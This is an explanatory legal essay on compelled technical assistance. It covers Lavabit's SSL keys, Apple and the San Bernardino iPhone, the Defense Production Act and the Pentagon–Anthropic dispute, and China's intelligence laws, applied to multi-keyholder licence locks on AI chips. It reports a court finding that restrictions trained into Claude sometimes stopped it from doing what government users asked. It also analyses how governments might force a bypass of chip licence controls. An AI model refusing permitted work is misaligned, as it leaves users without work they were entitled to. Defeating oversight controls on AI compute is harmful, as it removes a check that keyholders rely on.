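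### One Lavabit user and everyone's keys

Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, an email service with more than 400,000 users. It encrypted the traffic between its servers and its users' computers with SSL, a standard protocol. A private SSL key decrypts traffic and proves to a user's computer that it has reached the real server. As Judge Agee explained in *In re Under Seal* (2014), someone with a copy of the key could read messages in transit, sometimes decrypt old ones, and impersonate the server. Lavabit had only five key pairs, one for each mail protocol it supported, so a copy of a single private key could expose all its users.

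On 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge allowed the FBI to attach a "pen/trap" device to Lavabit's system and required Lavabit to give any technical help needed to install it. The device could record details such as senders, recipients and login times, but not the content of messages. The order covered one account. The court kept the user's name secret, but Courthouse News identified him as Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who had leaked documents about American surveillance.

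Levison refused at first. Two weeks later he offered to collect the data himself, without handing over the keys, for $2,000. He would deliver it after 60 days, or at intervals when he had time. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government replied that it needed the data in real time and could not check the accuracy of whatever he chose to provide.

On 16 July the district court issued a warrant that expressly covered the SSL keys. Levison let the FBI install its device, but without the keys the FBI could not tell which encrypted traffic belonged to its target. On 1 August Judge Claude Hilton ordered Levison to hand over the keys by five o'clock the next day. The keys would in practice give the government access to every user's data, but Hilton thought it reasonable to expect that the government would not collect all of it.

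Just before the deadline, Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible, and said it contained the keys. The government asked for an electronic copy. When none came, the court imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day on Levison and Lavabit until they supplied one. Levison handed it over two days later, on 7 August, and then shut Lavabit down. The FBI had lost about six weeks of data on its target. According to the ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key*, Levison believed that Lavabit could no longer call itself secure after giving up its keys.

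Levison announced the closure in a public statement, saying he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people". He could not explain further because the case was under seal and the pen/trap statute bars a company from revealing such a device without the court's permission. The court unsealed much of the file that October. Levison had given up the keys before he closed the service, so the shutdown protected only future messages.

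### An appeal that settled little

Lavabit appealed the contempt finding. In its opening brief, it argued that neither the pen/trap statute nor the law behind the warrant allowed the government to demand private keys, and that the Fourth Amendment forbade such demands. The pen/trap statute requires a company to give the help "necessary to accomplish the installation" of a device. Lavabit read this as help with attaching the device, but not with making its output readable. A parallel provision for incoming messages also mentions the device's "operation", which is harder to read so narrowly.

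In April 2014 the federal appeals court in Virginia upheld the contempt finding without choosing between these readings. Agee wrote that Levison had never told the lower court it lacked authority under the pen/trap statute. Levison had only objected, in one sentence, that handing over the keys would compromise all the secure communications on his network. Appeals courts rarely consider new arguments unless the lower court made a plain error, and Lavabit had not argued that it did. Because the pen/trap order was enough to support the contempt finding, the judges did not consider the warrant or the Fourth Amendment.

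Levison had appeared without a lawyer at the July hearing, although Agee noted that a company probably cannot represent itself in federal court. Any small keyholder that receives an urgent, secret order could make the same mistake. It needs a lawyer who can raise every objection at the first hearing, because it may not be able to raise them later.

### What Apple had to sign

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Farook worked for the county, which had given him an iPhone. The FBI had a warrant to search the phone, and the county consented. Nobody knew the passcode, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the phone's security features would erase its data after ten failed tries.

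On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. It required Apple's help to achieve three things:

- bypass or disable the automatic erasure
- let the FBI enter passcodes electronically
- remove any delay that the software added between guesses.

The FBI could then try every possible passcode. The order suggested a signed software file that would run only on that phone, in its temporary memory. Apple could keep the phone on its premises while the FBI sent guesses remotely, or it could propose another method.

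The FBI could not do this alone because an iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) explains that each phone has a unique number, which Apple's server adds to the operating system before signing it. If a thief altered that operating system to run on a second iPhone, the signature would become invalid. Apple could therefore help with one phone without exposing any others, whereas Lavabit's keys opened all its users' traffic.

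This did not answer Apple's wider objection that the government would keep making such requests. Each program would open only one phone, but prosecutors could ask for a new program for every phone they held.

The Justice Department called Apple's source code and signature "the keys to the kingdom". In a footnote to the same document, it said it had not demanded the source code and signing key because it thought Apple would like that even less, but that handing them over might save Apple's programmers some work if Apple preferred to do so. It cited the Lavabit appeal in support. That case showed that a court would punish a company for withholding a key, but the appeal judges never decided whether the government was entitled to it.

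### The All Writs Act

Pym relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". A writ is a formal court order. A court can use the Act only to support business it already has, such as carrying out a search warrant. It can hold a company in contempt for disobeying the resulting order.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The FBI was investigating illegal gambling and had permission to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. The phone company refused to lease the FBI the spare lines it needed to record them unnoticed. By five votes to four, the Court held that a judge could compel the company to help. Courts have since drawn three factors from the decision: how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavy a burden the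 order imposes, and whether the company's help is necessary.

Two weeks after Pym's order, Magistrate Judge Orenstein in New York applied the same factors to an iPhone that agents had seized from a drug dealer in Queens, but refused to order Apple to unlock it (*In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc.*, 2016).

| Factor | Supreme Court on the phone company | Justice Department on the San Bernardino iPhone | Orenstein on the Queens iPhone |
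|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Suspects were using the company's own lines, and it was a regulated utility with a duty to the public. | Apple keeps control of its phones by deciding what software they can run. | The dealer owned the phone. Apple had no part in the crime and was only declining to help. |
| Burden | The work took little effort, the FBI paid for it, and the company used the same devices itself. | Six to ten employees would need two to four weeks, and the government would pay reasonable costs. | Apple had already helped at least 70 times, more requests were pending, and the work harmed its reputation for security. |
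| Necessity | The FBI could find no other way to record the numbers without alerting the suspects. | The FBI could not run its own software without Apple's signature. | In another case, the government had said it had technology that could bypass an iPhone's passcode. |

Orenstein's more basic objection was that the Act allows only orders "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", which he held excludes a power that Congress has considered and chosen not to grant. Congress had debated for years whether to make technology companies help investigators get past encryption, and had passed no such law. To test the government's theory, he asked whether a court could force a drug maker that opposed the death penalty to supply drugs for an execution. The government replied only that it depended on the facts.

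The Justice Department had a better precedent for compelled programming than Orenstein's example suggests. In 1980 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld an order that made a telephone company program twelve of its computers to trace calls, despite the company's complaints that this tied up key staff and risked malfunctions. But those programs traced calls on the company's own network, while Apple would have had to write software to defeat a protection it had sold to customers.

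The law professors Robert Chesney and Steve Vladeck took a position between the two, in a passage that Durusau quotes on his blog. They thought the Act could require a company to help the government use an existing weakness in its software, but not to spend resources creating a significant new one. Apple could bypass the older operating system on the Queens phone without writing a new one, so their test might have allowed an order for that phone but not Pym's order.

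### Is a signature speech?

Apple also relied on the First Amendment, which generally prevents the government from forcing people to express views they do not hold. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Apple on behalf of 46 technologists. The EFF argued that signing code digitally is a public endorsement of it, so ordering a company to sign weakened software is like ordering someone to sign a letter the government dictated.

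Andrew Appel, a computer scientist who signed the brief, distinguished writing the program from signing it in Princeton CITP's *Apple/FBI*. American courts have treated computer code as speech, which gave Apple an argument against writing the program. But Appel argued that even if the FBI wrote the program itself, the government could not make Apple sign it. This distinction matters for chip licences because a keyholder only has to sign them.

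The Justice Department replied that the order compelled Apple to unlock a phone, and that any effect on speech was incidental. It added that nobody outside Apple would see the code, and that the public would know Apple had acted under compulsion. The department relied on a 2006 Supreme Court decision that law schools had to host military recruiters even if they opposed the military's policies. The Court had reasoned that hosting recruiters did not express agreement with them.

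The department's argument is strong where a signature works only as a password for a machine, but weaker where people rely on it as a statement of fact. Neil Richards, a law professor quoted by Princeton CITP, doubted the broad claim that all code is protected speech. He thought Apple might still win on the narrower claim that the government would be forcing it to certify to a trusting customer that an update was genuine when it was not. Richards called the law on this question "underdeveloped", and no court has developed it since, because the San Bernardino case ended before Pym could rule on Apple's objections.

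### The FBI finds another way in

On 21 March 2016, the day before the hearing, the government told Pym that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. Pym then withdrew the order. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that poor coordination within the FBI had delayed its search for outside help. Apple could have used that finding to argue that the order was unnecessary.

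The New York case ended similarly. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc.* shows that the government asked a more senior judge to grant the order Orenstein had refused. In April it dropped the request after someone gave it the passcode. Orenstein's opinion does not bind other courts, and Pym issued her order before hearing from Apple, so neither decision gives a future keyholder much certainty.

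The two sides came close to another test in 2020, when the Attorney General publicly pressed Apple to unlock two iPhones belonging to a gunman who had killed three people at a naval base in Florida. Again, the FBI got into the phones without Apple's help.

Investigators have continued to use the All Writs Act for less controversial help. Courts have ordered Sabre, which runs a large travel booking system, to tell the FBI when suspects make new bookings. Forbes asked courts to unseal other orders to travel companies, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the public has no right to see such material while the investigation is active. Apple could rally public support because the government had sought its order openly. The next company to receive an order to sign software might have to fight it in secret, as Levison did.

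### One American holder out of five

Suppose investigators have a warrant for data in a cluster of governed AI chips housed by the American cloud operator in the five-keyholder example. Nobody can read the data unless the chips are running.

If the court followed the Lavabit orders, it would demand the operator's key share. The pen/trap statute would be a poor basis for this, because it concerns records of communications. A warrant for whatever is needed to decrypt the data would be a better basis, though the operator could object that its share is used to sign licences and doesn't decrypt anything. If the government obtained the share, it could produce one of the three signatures needed for every future licence, including those for other clusters.

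An order to sign, like the one Apple received, would be easier to justify. The random number in each licence request ties the licence to particular chips, much as Apple's program would have worked on only one phone. The operator is closely connected to the case because the data is in its building. Its argument about burden would also be weaker than Apple's, since signing is routine and takes minutes. Its best reply would be that the licence system exists so that holders can refuse, and that forced signatures would destroy the trust of the other four holders.

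The threshold helps the operator dispute necessity. Its signature is useless if investigators can obtain only one other, and they do not need it if three other holders are willing to sign. A court could also compel the American chip maker, but the third signature would have to come from abroad, so the operator could argue that its own signature achieves nothing until a foreign holder agrees. The Justice Department argued in 2016 that help need not be absolutely necessary, and a judge who accepted that might still order the two American signatures first and leave investigators to look for the third.

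The operator's free speech argument would depend partly on the type of signature. A multisignature licence names the operator as a signer. If the holders' agreement defines a signature as a statement that the signer has reviewed and approved the use, a forced signature would be a false statement to the other holders. This is harder to argue with a threshold signature, because nobody can tell from the licence that the operator endorsed the use.

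The chip maker is more exposed if the chips accept new firmware on its signature alone. A court could then order it to sign a version that skips the licence check on this one cluster. Such an order would closely resemble Pym's order to Apple. The chip maker could not use the threshold to argue about necessity, because it could do the work alone. If firmware also needs three holders' signatures, as Aarne and Petrie's design would allow, the government would again have to find a third holder to sign.

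Levison could close Lavabit because he alone controlled it. If the cloud operator resigned and destroyed its share, the other four holders could still issue licences unless two of them refused. If the operator destroyed its share after receiving an order, it could be held in contempt or prosecuted for obstruction.

Neither case would help a government that wanted the chips for its own use, because there would be no warrant or court proceeding for the signature to support. The government would need a different kind of law, such as the Defense Production Act.

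## United States: the Defense Production Act and the Anthropic dispute

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the US president direct private industry in the name of national defence. Its powers go beyond obtaining information, so the government could try to use them to make a chip run. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. He excluded Anthropic from military supply chains instead, so no court has ruled on whether he could have used the Act against the company.

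### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Title I contains the Act's main powers of compulsion. Under it, the president can:

- require companies to fill defence orders before their other orders
- require anyone he finds capable of filling such an order to accept it
- allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence.

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government regularly uses the priority power, including for software. Applied to an AI company, this power would put the government ahead of other customers for the same product. Compelled acceptance goes further, because it can force a company to serve a customer it does not want. Officials used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian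 factories, but have barely used it since.

The Act applies to any person or organisation, not only communications companies. It defines national defence to include energy, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the free-market Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains of an "ever-expanding definition".

Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. A company that obeys is not liable for damages that result, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Like the immunity under a British national security notice, this rule would protect a keyholder in its own country's courts.

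### When a company can reject an order

A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, governs "rated" orders, which carry an official priority rating. A company must normally accept them, and it cannot charge the government more than it charges comparable customers. It has 10 or 15 working days to answer, depending on the rating, with shorter deadlines in emergencies. It must reject an order it cannot fill by the required date and tell the customer the earliest date it could fill it.

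It may also reject an order in certain other cases. Those most useful to a keyholder are:

- The customer will not or cannot meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

The Commerce Department can override all of these grounds, so a keyholder cannot count on them if the government is determined.

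### The reporting power in Title VII

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to require developers of very powerful models to report on their training, their safety tests and the security of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The order also required the owners of very large computing clusters to report them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

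Rozenshtein thinks Biden's order makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act does not cover AI. But the order imposed a duty to report, which is far lighter than a duty to supply. Under a similar order for governed chips, the government could learn where the chips were and who held the keys, but the order would not make anyone sign a licence.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how Claude could be used and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*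 (2026).

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act by then.

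### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under one of them must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the supply chain risk designation while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

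In its final ruling on 27 August, the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond in advance, and gone beyond what the procurement law allowed. The court noted that a threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which was inconsistent with the claim that it was a danger. The government had also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

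The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas wrote for a majority of two that the Pentagon had ample reason to see a risk. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation already under way.

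The majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term. It pointed out that officials had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion.

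Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant it.

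### A shared lock as a supply-chain risk

The September decision matters to designers of chip licences even though it does not force anyone to supply anything. The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product or its operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic could not switch off Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and its two disputed restrictions were only contract terms. But the holders of a chip licence could stop the Pentagon's chips by refusing to renew it.

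Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A multi-party lock is designed to give its keyholders something close to that veto. They could argue that a refusal under published rules is not manipulation, since the buyer knew about the lock when it bought the chips. The D.C. Circuit's decision weakens that argument, because the Pentagon had also known about Anthropic's restrictions.

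As a result, the armed forces would probably buy chips without the lock. An exclusion could also cost a keyholder far more than the Act's $10,000 fine. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### An existing product or a new one?

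Rozenshtein argues that if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, the outcome would have depended on what Hegseth demanded. Supplying Claude without the contractual restrictions might count as selling an existing product on new terms. Retraining Claude to remove restrictions built into the model looks much more like making a new product. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but the analysis, published the day after the ultimatum, gives both sides' arguments.

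The government's best argument against the contractual restrictions is that removing them would leave Claude's weights and abilities unchanged. The allocation power also lets the president set the "conditions" on which a company provides a service. The California court's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions would help the government.

Anthropic's best reply is that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them. Even its special terms for the Pentagon always included the two disputed limits. The Act does not clearly authorise the government to make a company supply something it does not normally offer. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have to grant that power explicitly, although some agencies have read the Act more broadly. The Supreme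 Court has also been sceptical when officials claim vast powers under unclear statutes.

Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government on contract terms. On retraining, the government could cite the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. But a court might hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product, as Judge Orenstein did in the Queens iPhone case. The government would have a better legal basis than the All Writs Act gave it against Apple, because Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to compel companies. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a company's choices in training a model are protected speech.

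### Is a signature a service?

The Act defines "services" to include any effort "needed for or incidental to" the use of an industrial resource or critical technology item, or to other national defence programmes. Signing a chip licence fits this definition well.

Suppose the Pentagon rents a cluster of governed chips and orders the American cloud operator in the five-keyholder example to sign licences for it. The operator could object that its service is an independent review, which may end in a refusal, and that it has never offered to sign on demand. This resembles Anthropic's argument that its restrictions are part of Claude. The government could reply that the operator signs the same kind of licence for other customers every week. The government's argument is probably better, because the definition covers "any effort" and the signing process would not change.

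The operator would have a stronger case if the keyholders' agreement set standard conditions for everyone, such as a safety review before each renewal. If the Pentagon refused the review, it would be refusing the regular terms of sale, which is a ground for rejecting an order. The Commerce Department could override that ground, but only expressly, and the operator could then challenge the override in court.

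A demand for the signing key itself would be harder to justify. The Act's definition of "materials" includes technical information ancillary to the use of a product, and the government might argue that this covers a key. But a keyholder that has never given its key to any customer can argue that it does not supply the key.

The government could also use the Act to keep chips off. The Commerce Department's allocation rules let it prohibit the use of particular services or divert them to another purpose, so it might forbid the two American keyholders from signing for a certain cluster. The government would again need a third holder.

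Rated orders do not bind suppliers abroad. The Pentagon has non-binding arrangements with Britain and Australia under which companies there can agree to give its orders priority. The British institute and the Australian university could therefore choose to provide a signature, but American law would not compel them to.

### Is a chip without its lock a new product?

The government would not need a third signature if the American chip maker could remove the lock. But if the signature check is part of the circuit, an unlocked chip would be a new product on almost any view, and making it would take years.

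Firmware is a closer case. The maker could argue that it does not offer a version without the check, and that creating one would resemble retraining Claude. The government could reply that the maker regularly issues firmware updates, and that changing the required number of signatures from three to one is a small edit to an existing product. A court that thought the size of the job mattered might well side with the government. Even then, a rule requiring joint signatures on firmware would keep the maker from installing the edit alone.

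The maker would lose its best argument, the "new product" defence, if it already sold an unlocked version, for example to the armed forces or to customers in exempt countries. The government could then order more of an existing product, and the priority power would put its order ahead of other buyers' orders. To keep the defence, the maker would have to put the lock on every chip of that type.

### An order that a company can talk about

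Unlike the British law on notices, Title I does not forbid the recipient to disclose an order. It also does not require the government to keep the order secret, whereas Section 702 requires this for a directive. The press reported Hegseth's threat almost at once, and Amodei answered it in public. A keyholder that received a rated order could normally warn the other four, who could refuse to sign, replace its key or support it in court. If the order concerned classified work, separate secrecy rules could prevent the warning.

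A court challenge does not automatically suspend the duty to comply. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, expects that the criminal penalty would lead a company to obey under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. A keyholder might have to sign one licence in the meantime, but if it won, it could refuse the next renewal.

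The threat of an order may also be enough to make a company cooperate. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time of the ultimatum. Anthropic's refusal shows that this pressure can fail against a company willing to lose government business. A small foundation may find that loss easier to accept than a large cloud operator with many federal contracts would.

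### Trump's September statement and the Act's expiry

Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that President Trump said in September 2026 that the government could already rein in threats from AI with the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws. Trump was talking about restraining AI, whereas Hegseth had wanted to make a company supply more of its technology. Restraint could mean ordering the keyholders of governed chips to withhold licences. Experts warned that nobody had tested these laws against the most advanced AI models.

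The Act's main powers are temporary. In February they were due to expire in September 2026. By the time of Trump's statement, the expiry date had moved to December, and Congress had not renewed the powers beyond that. If they lapse, the government cannot issue new orders under Title I, although the Act preserves contracts already placed.

The Military Selective Service Act would still give the president an older power that has no expiry date. It lets him order "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses, and disobeying carries up to three years in prison. The Act does not mention services, so the government could use it more easily to buy unlocked chips than to obtain a signature.

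## China: Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to help the intelligence services. British and American surveillance laws apply mainly to communications companies and tie the help they require to the collection of information. Article 7 states neither limit, and lawyers have argued since 2017 about what it means and whether its wording matters.

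### The duty and the powers behind it

Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies lawfully carrying out this work may require "relevant" organisations and citizens to give "necessary" help. The Chinese verb translated here as "require", *yaoqiu*, can mean either to request or to demand. The agencies include the state security services and the intelligence arms of the police and the armed forces.

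Two other articles give officers more concrete powers. Under Article 16, an officer with approval and identification can enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take files, materials and items. Under Article 17, officers can requisition vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings, and install their own equipment there. They must return the property afterwards and pay for its use and for any loss.

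These powers could matter to a keyholder whose key sits in a hardware module that never releases it, because officers could take the module or take over the room where it stands. They would still need any passwords or staff approvals the module requires, but they could demand those under Article 14.

The law also contains protections. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets. Article 27 lets anyone report an abuse and requires the authority that receives the report to investigate and reply.

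No judge or other independent person has to approve a demand for help, and the law has no procedure for suspending one. The law does not define "intelligence", and Article 2 connects intelligence work with nearly every national interest, including sovereignty, public well-being and economic development. The 2018 amendment only updated a list of government departments that help to resettle people who have worked for the intelligence services.

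### The cost of refusing and the cost of telling

Article 28 punishes anyone who obstructs intelligence work. The police or state security can warn the person or detain them for up to 15 days, or the intelligence agency can recommend that their employer discipline them. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, the Criminal Law applies. Its Article 277 allows up to three years in prison for intentionally obstructing a state security task if the obstruction has serious consequences, even without violence.

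Leaking state secrets about intelligence work carries the same 15 days' detention under Article 29, but the criminal penalties are much heavier if the secret goes abroad. Article 111 of the Criminal Law normally sets a prison term of five to ten years for unlawfully giving state secrets to a foreign organisation, and up to life in especially serious cases. A keyholder could therefore risk a longer sentence for warning its partners than for refusing to act, as under the British key disclosure law, but the difference is far greater in China.

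### Laws with more specific technical duties

Other Chinese laws describe the required help more precisely and, in most cases, attach a penalty to refusal itself:

| Law | Who must help | What they must do | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorism Law (2015), Article 18 | Telecommunications operators and internet service providers | Provide technical interfaces, decryption and other support for preventing and investigating terrorism | 200,000 to 500,000 yuan, or more in serious cases, when the staff responsible also risk up to 15 days' detention |
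| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025), Article 30 | Network operators | Give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in the 2016 version |
| Data Security Law (2021), Article 35 | Organisations and individuals from whom the authorities seek data | Cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
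| Counter-Espionage Law (2023), Article 32 | Anyone with relevant information | Provide it truthfully when state security agencies investigate espionage | Up to 10 days' detention and 30,000 yuan for someone who knows of an espionage crime |

The fines are small for a large company, since 500,000 yuan is about $74,000.

The Counter-Terrorism Law comes closest to ordering companies to use a decryption key or redesign a system. An early draft would also have made them submit their encryption schemes to the authorities, and President Obama objected publicly in 2015. Legislators dropped that requirement but kept the duties to provide interfaces and decryption.

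The Cybersecurity Law covers far more organisations. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the version in force since January 2026, defines a "network operator" as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides network services. A network can be any system of computers that stores, sends or processes information, so the owner of a cluster of AI chips in China would qualify, as would almost any institute with an office network.

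Article 24 of the same law forbids suppliers to install malicious programs, which gives a Chinese chip maker a legal argument against planting a back door in a shared lock. But it also requires suppliers to report security flaws to the authorities, within two days under rules issued in 2021. If a Chinese supplier found a way around the licence check, the government might learn of it before the other keyholders did.

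The Counter-Espionage Law has a narrower purpose, but the 2023 revision widened its scope. According to China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), espionage now includes stealing or illegally providing state secrets or any other document, data or material related to national security. A keyholder's ordinary report to foreign partners about who is using which chips might count as espionage under that definition.

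### Does Article 7 require active help?

In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), the security analyst Murray Scot Tanner argued that the law marked a change from "defense" to "offense". The older Counter-Espionage Law obliged organisations to prevent spying against China, while the new law, as Tanner read it, created a duty to help China gather intelligence. He also pointed out that the law does not distinguish obstruction from a failure to help, so officials might punish someone who did nothing.

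Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who runs the website China Law Translate, warned in 2024 against reading so much into Article 7. He doubted that legislators meant it to require active participation in gathering information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, because the penalties apply only to obstruction, and the words "in accordance with law" bring in other statutes, including the one on personal data. Daum thought the best clue to what "intelligence work" means was Article 11, which concerns information about foreign-linked activities that endanger China's security or interests.

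Daum has the better argument about Article 7 read on its own, because it resembles the general civic duties in many Chinese laws. Tanner's reading is stronger when Article 7 is read with Article 14, which lets an officer turn the general duty into a specific demand. Limiting the law to defensive purposes would not exclude much, since information about a foreign military's AI programme could easily count as information about a danger to China. Daum also accepted that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever the statute meant.

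Some commentators go further than either and overstate the law, which contains no duty to look for secrets unasked. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes the law as forcing all Chinese people to become intelligence collectors.

### Huawei's legal opinions

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, had more to lose from the broad reading than any other company. It commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to American regulators in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, asked other lawyers about the opinion's main claims.

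Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers officials to make Huawei plant back doors. This is narrowly correct, since none of the statutes mentions back doors. Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoided saying what cooperation Huawei did owe. Zhong Lun replied that the law could not compel "malicious activities", which would violate the constitution's protection of privacy. Its opinion also relied on the rule that intelligence officers must respect a company's legitimate interests. Yang noted, however, that Chinese officials routinely ask technology companies for data whose disclosure would harm their customers.

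Huawei told the British Parliament that the London law firm Clifford Chance had reviewed Zhong Lun's opinion. Huawei said the firm had concluded that companies faced no sanctions for refusing to install back doors (The Register, 2019). But Clifford Chance was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, published by Sinopsis, a Czech project that studies China, says the firm's review explicitly warned against treating it as a legal opinion on that subject. Sinopsis added that one of the two authors of Zhong Lun's opinion belonged to the Communist Party and that Chinese lawyers who openly defy the party risk disbarment or prison. This is a reason to trust the opinion less, but it does not show that its reading of the statutes is wrong.

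Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, made a more fundamental objection. In a written reply, he found the Zhong Lun opinion unconvincing, largely because Chinese law does not restrain the government. In remarks reproduced in the blog post *Huawei*, he said that officials can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecution, and described China as "a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power". If Clarke is right, a keyholder could interpret the National Intelligence Law perfectly and still not know whether it could refuse to cooperate.

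Beijing has rejected the accusation several times. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice foreign minister, acknowledged that organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work but said China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad. The same month Premier Li Keqiang said China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and never would. Huawei's security chief, John Suffolk, told British MPs that the Chinese government had clarified that companies had no such duty, according to Computer Weekly.

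These are statements of policy, which the government can change or ignore. The legislature's Standing Committee could exempt overseas business by issuing a binding interpretation, but it has not done so.

### Subsidiaries and citizens abroad

Zhong Lun also claimed that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China were beyond the law's territorial reach. A Swedish law firm disagreed. Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019) points out that the Cybersecurity Law applies expressly to networks within China, while the National Intelligence Law has no such limit. Its analysis treats companies differently according to where their headquarters are:

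- If the parent company is Chinese, the law could cover the whole group, including subsidiaries abroad.
- If the parent company is foreign, the law covers its subsidiary in China but not the parent or the group's other companies abroad.

Even if the law did not apply directly to a foreign subsidiary, its Chinese parent company could use its ordinary powers as owner. It could instruct the subsidiary to help, or replace the subsidiary's managers with people who would. The firm also concluded that the law could apply to Chinese citizens living abroad, though obeying it might be illegal where they live.

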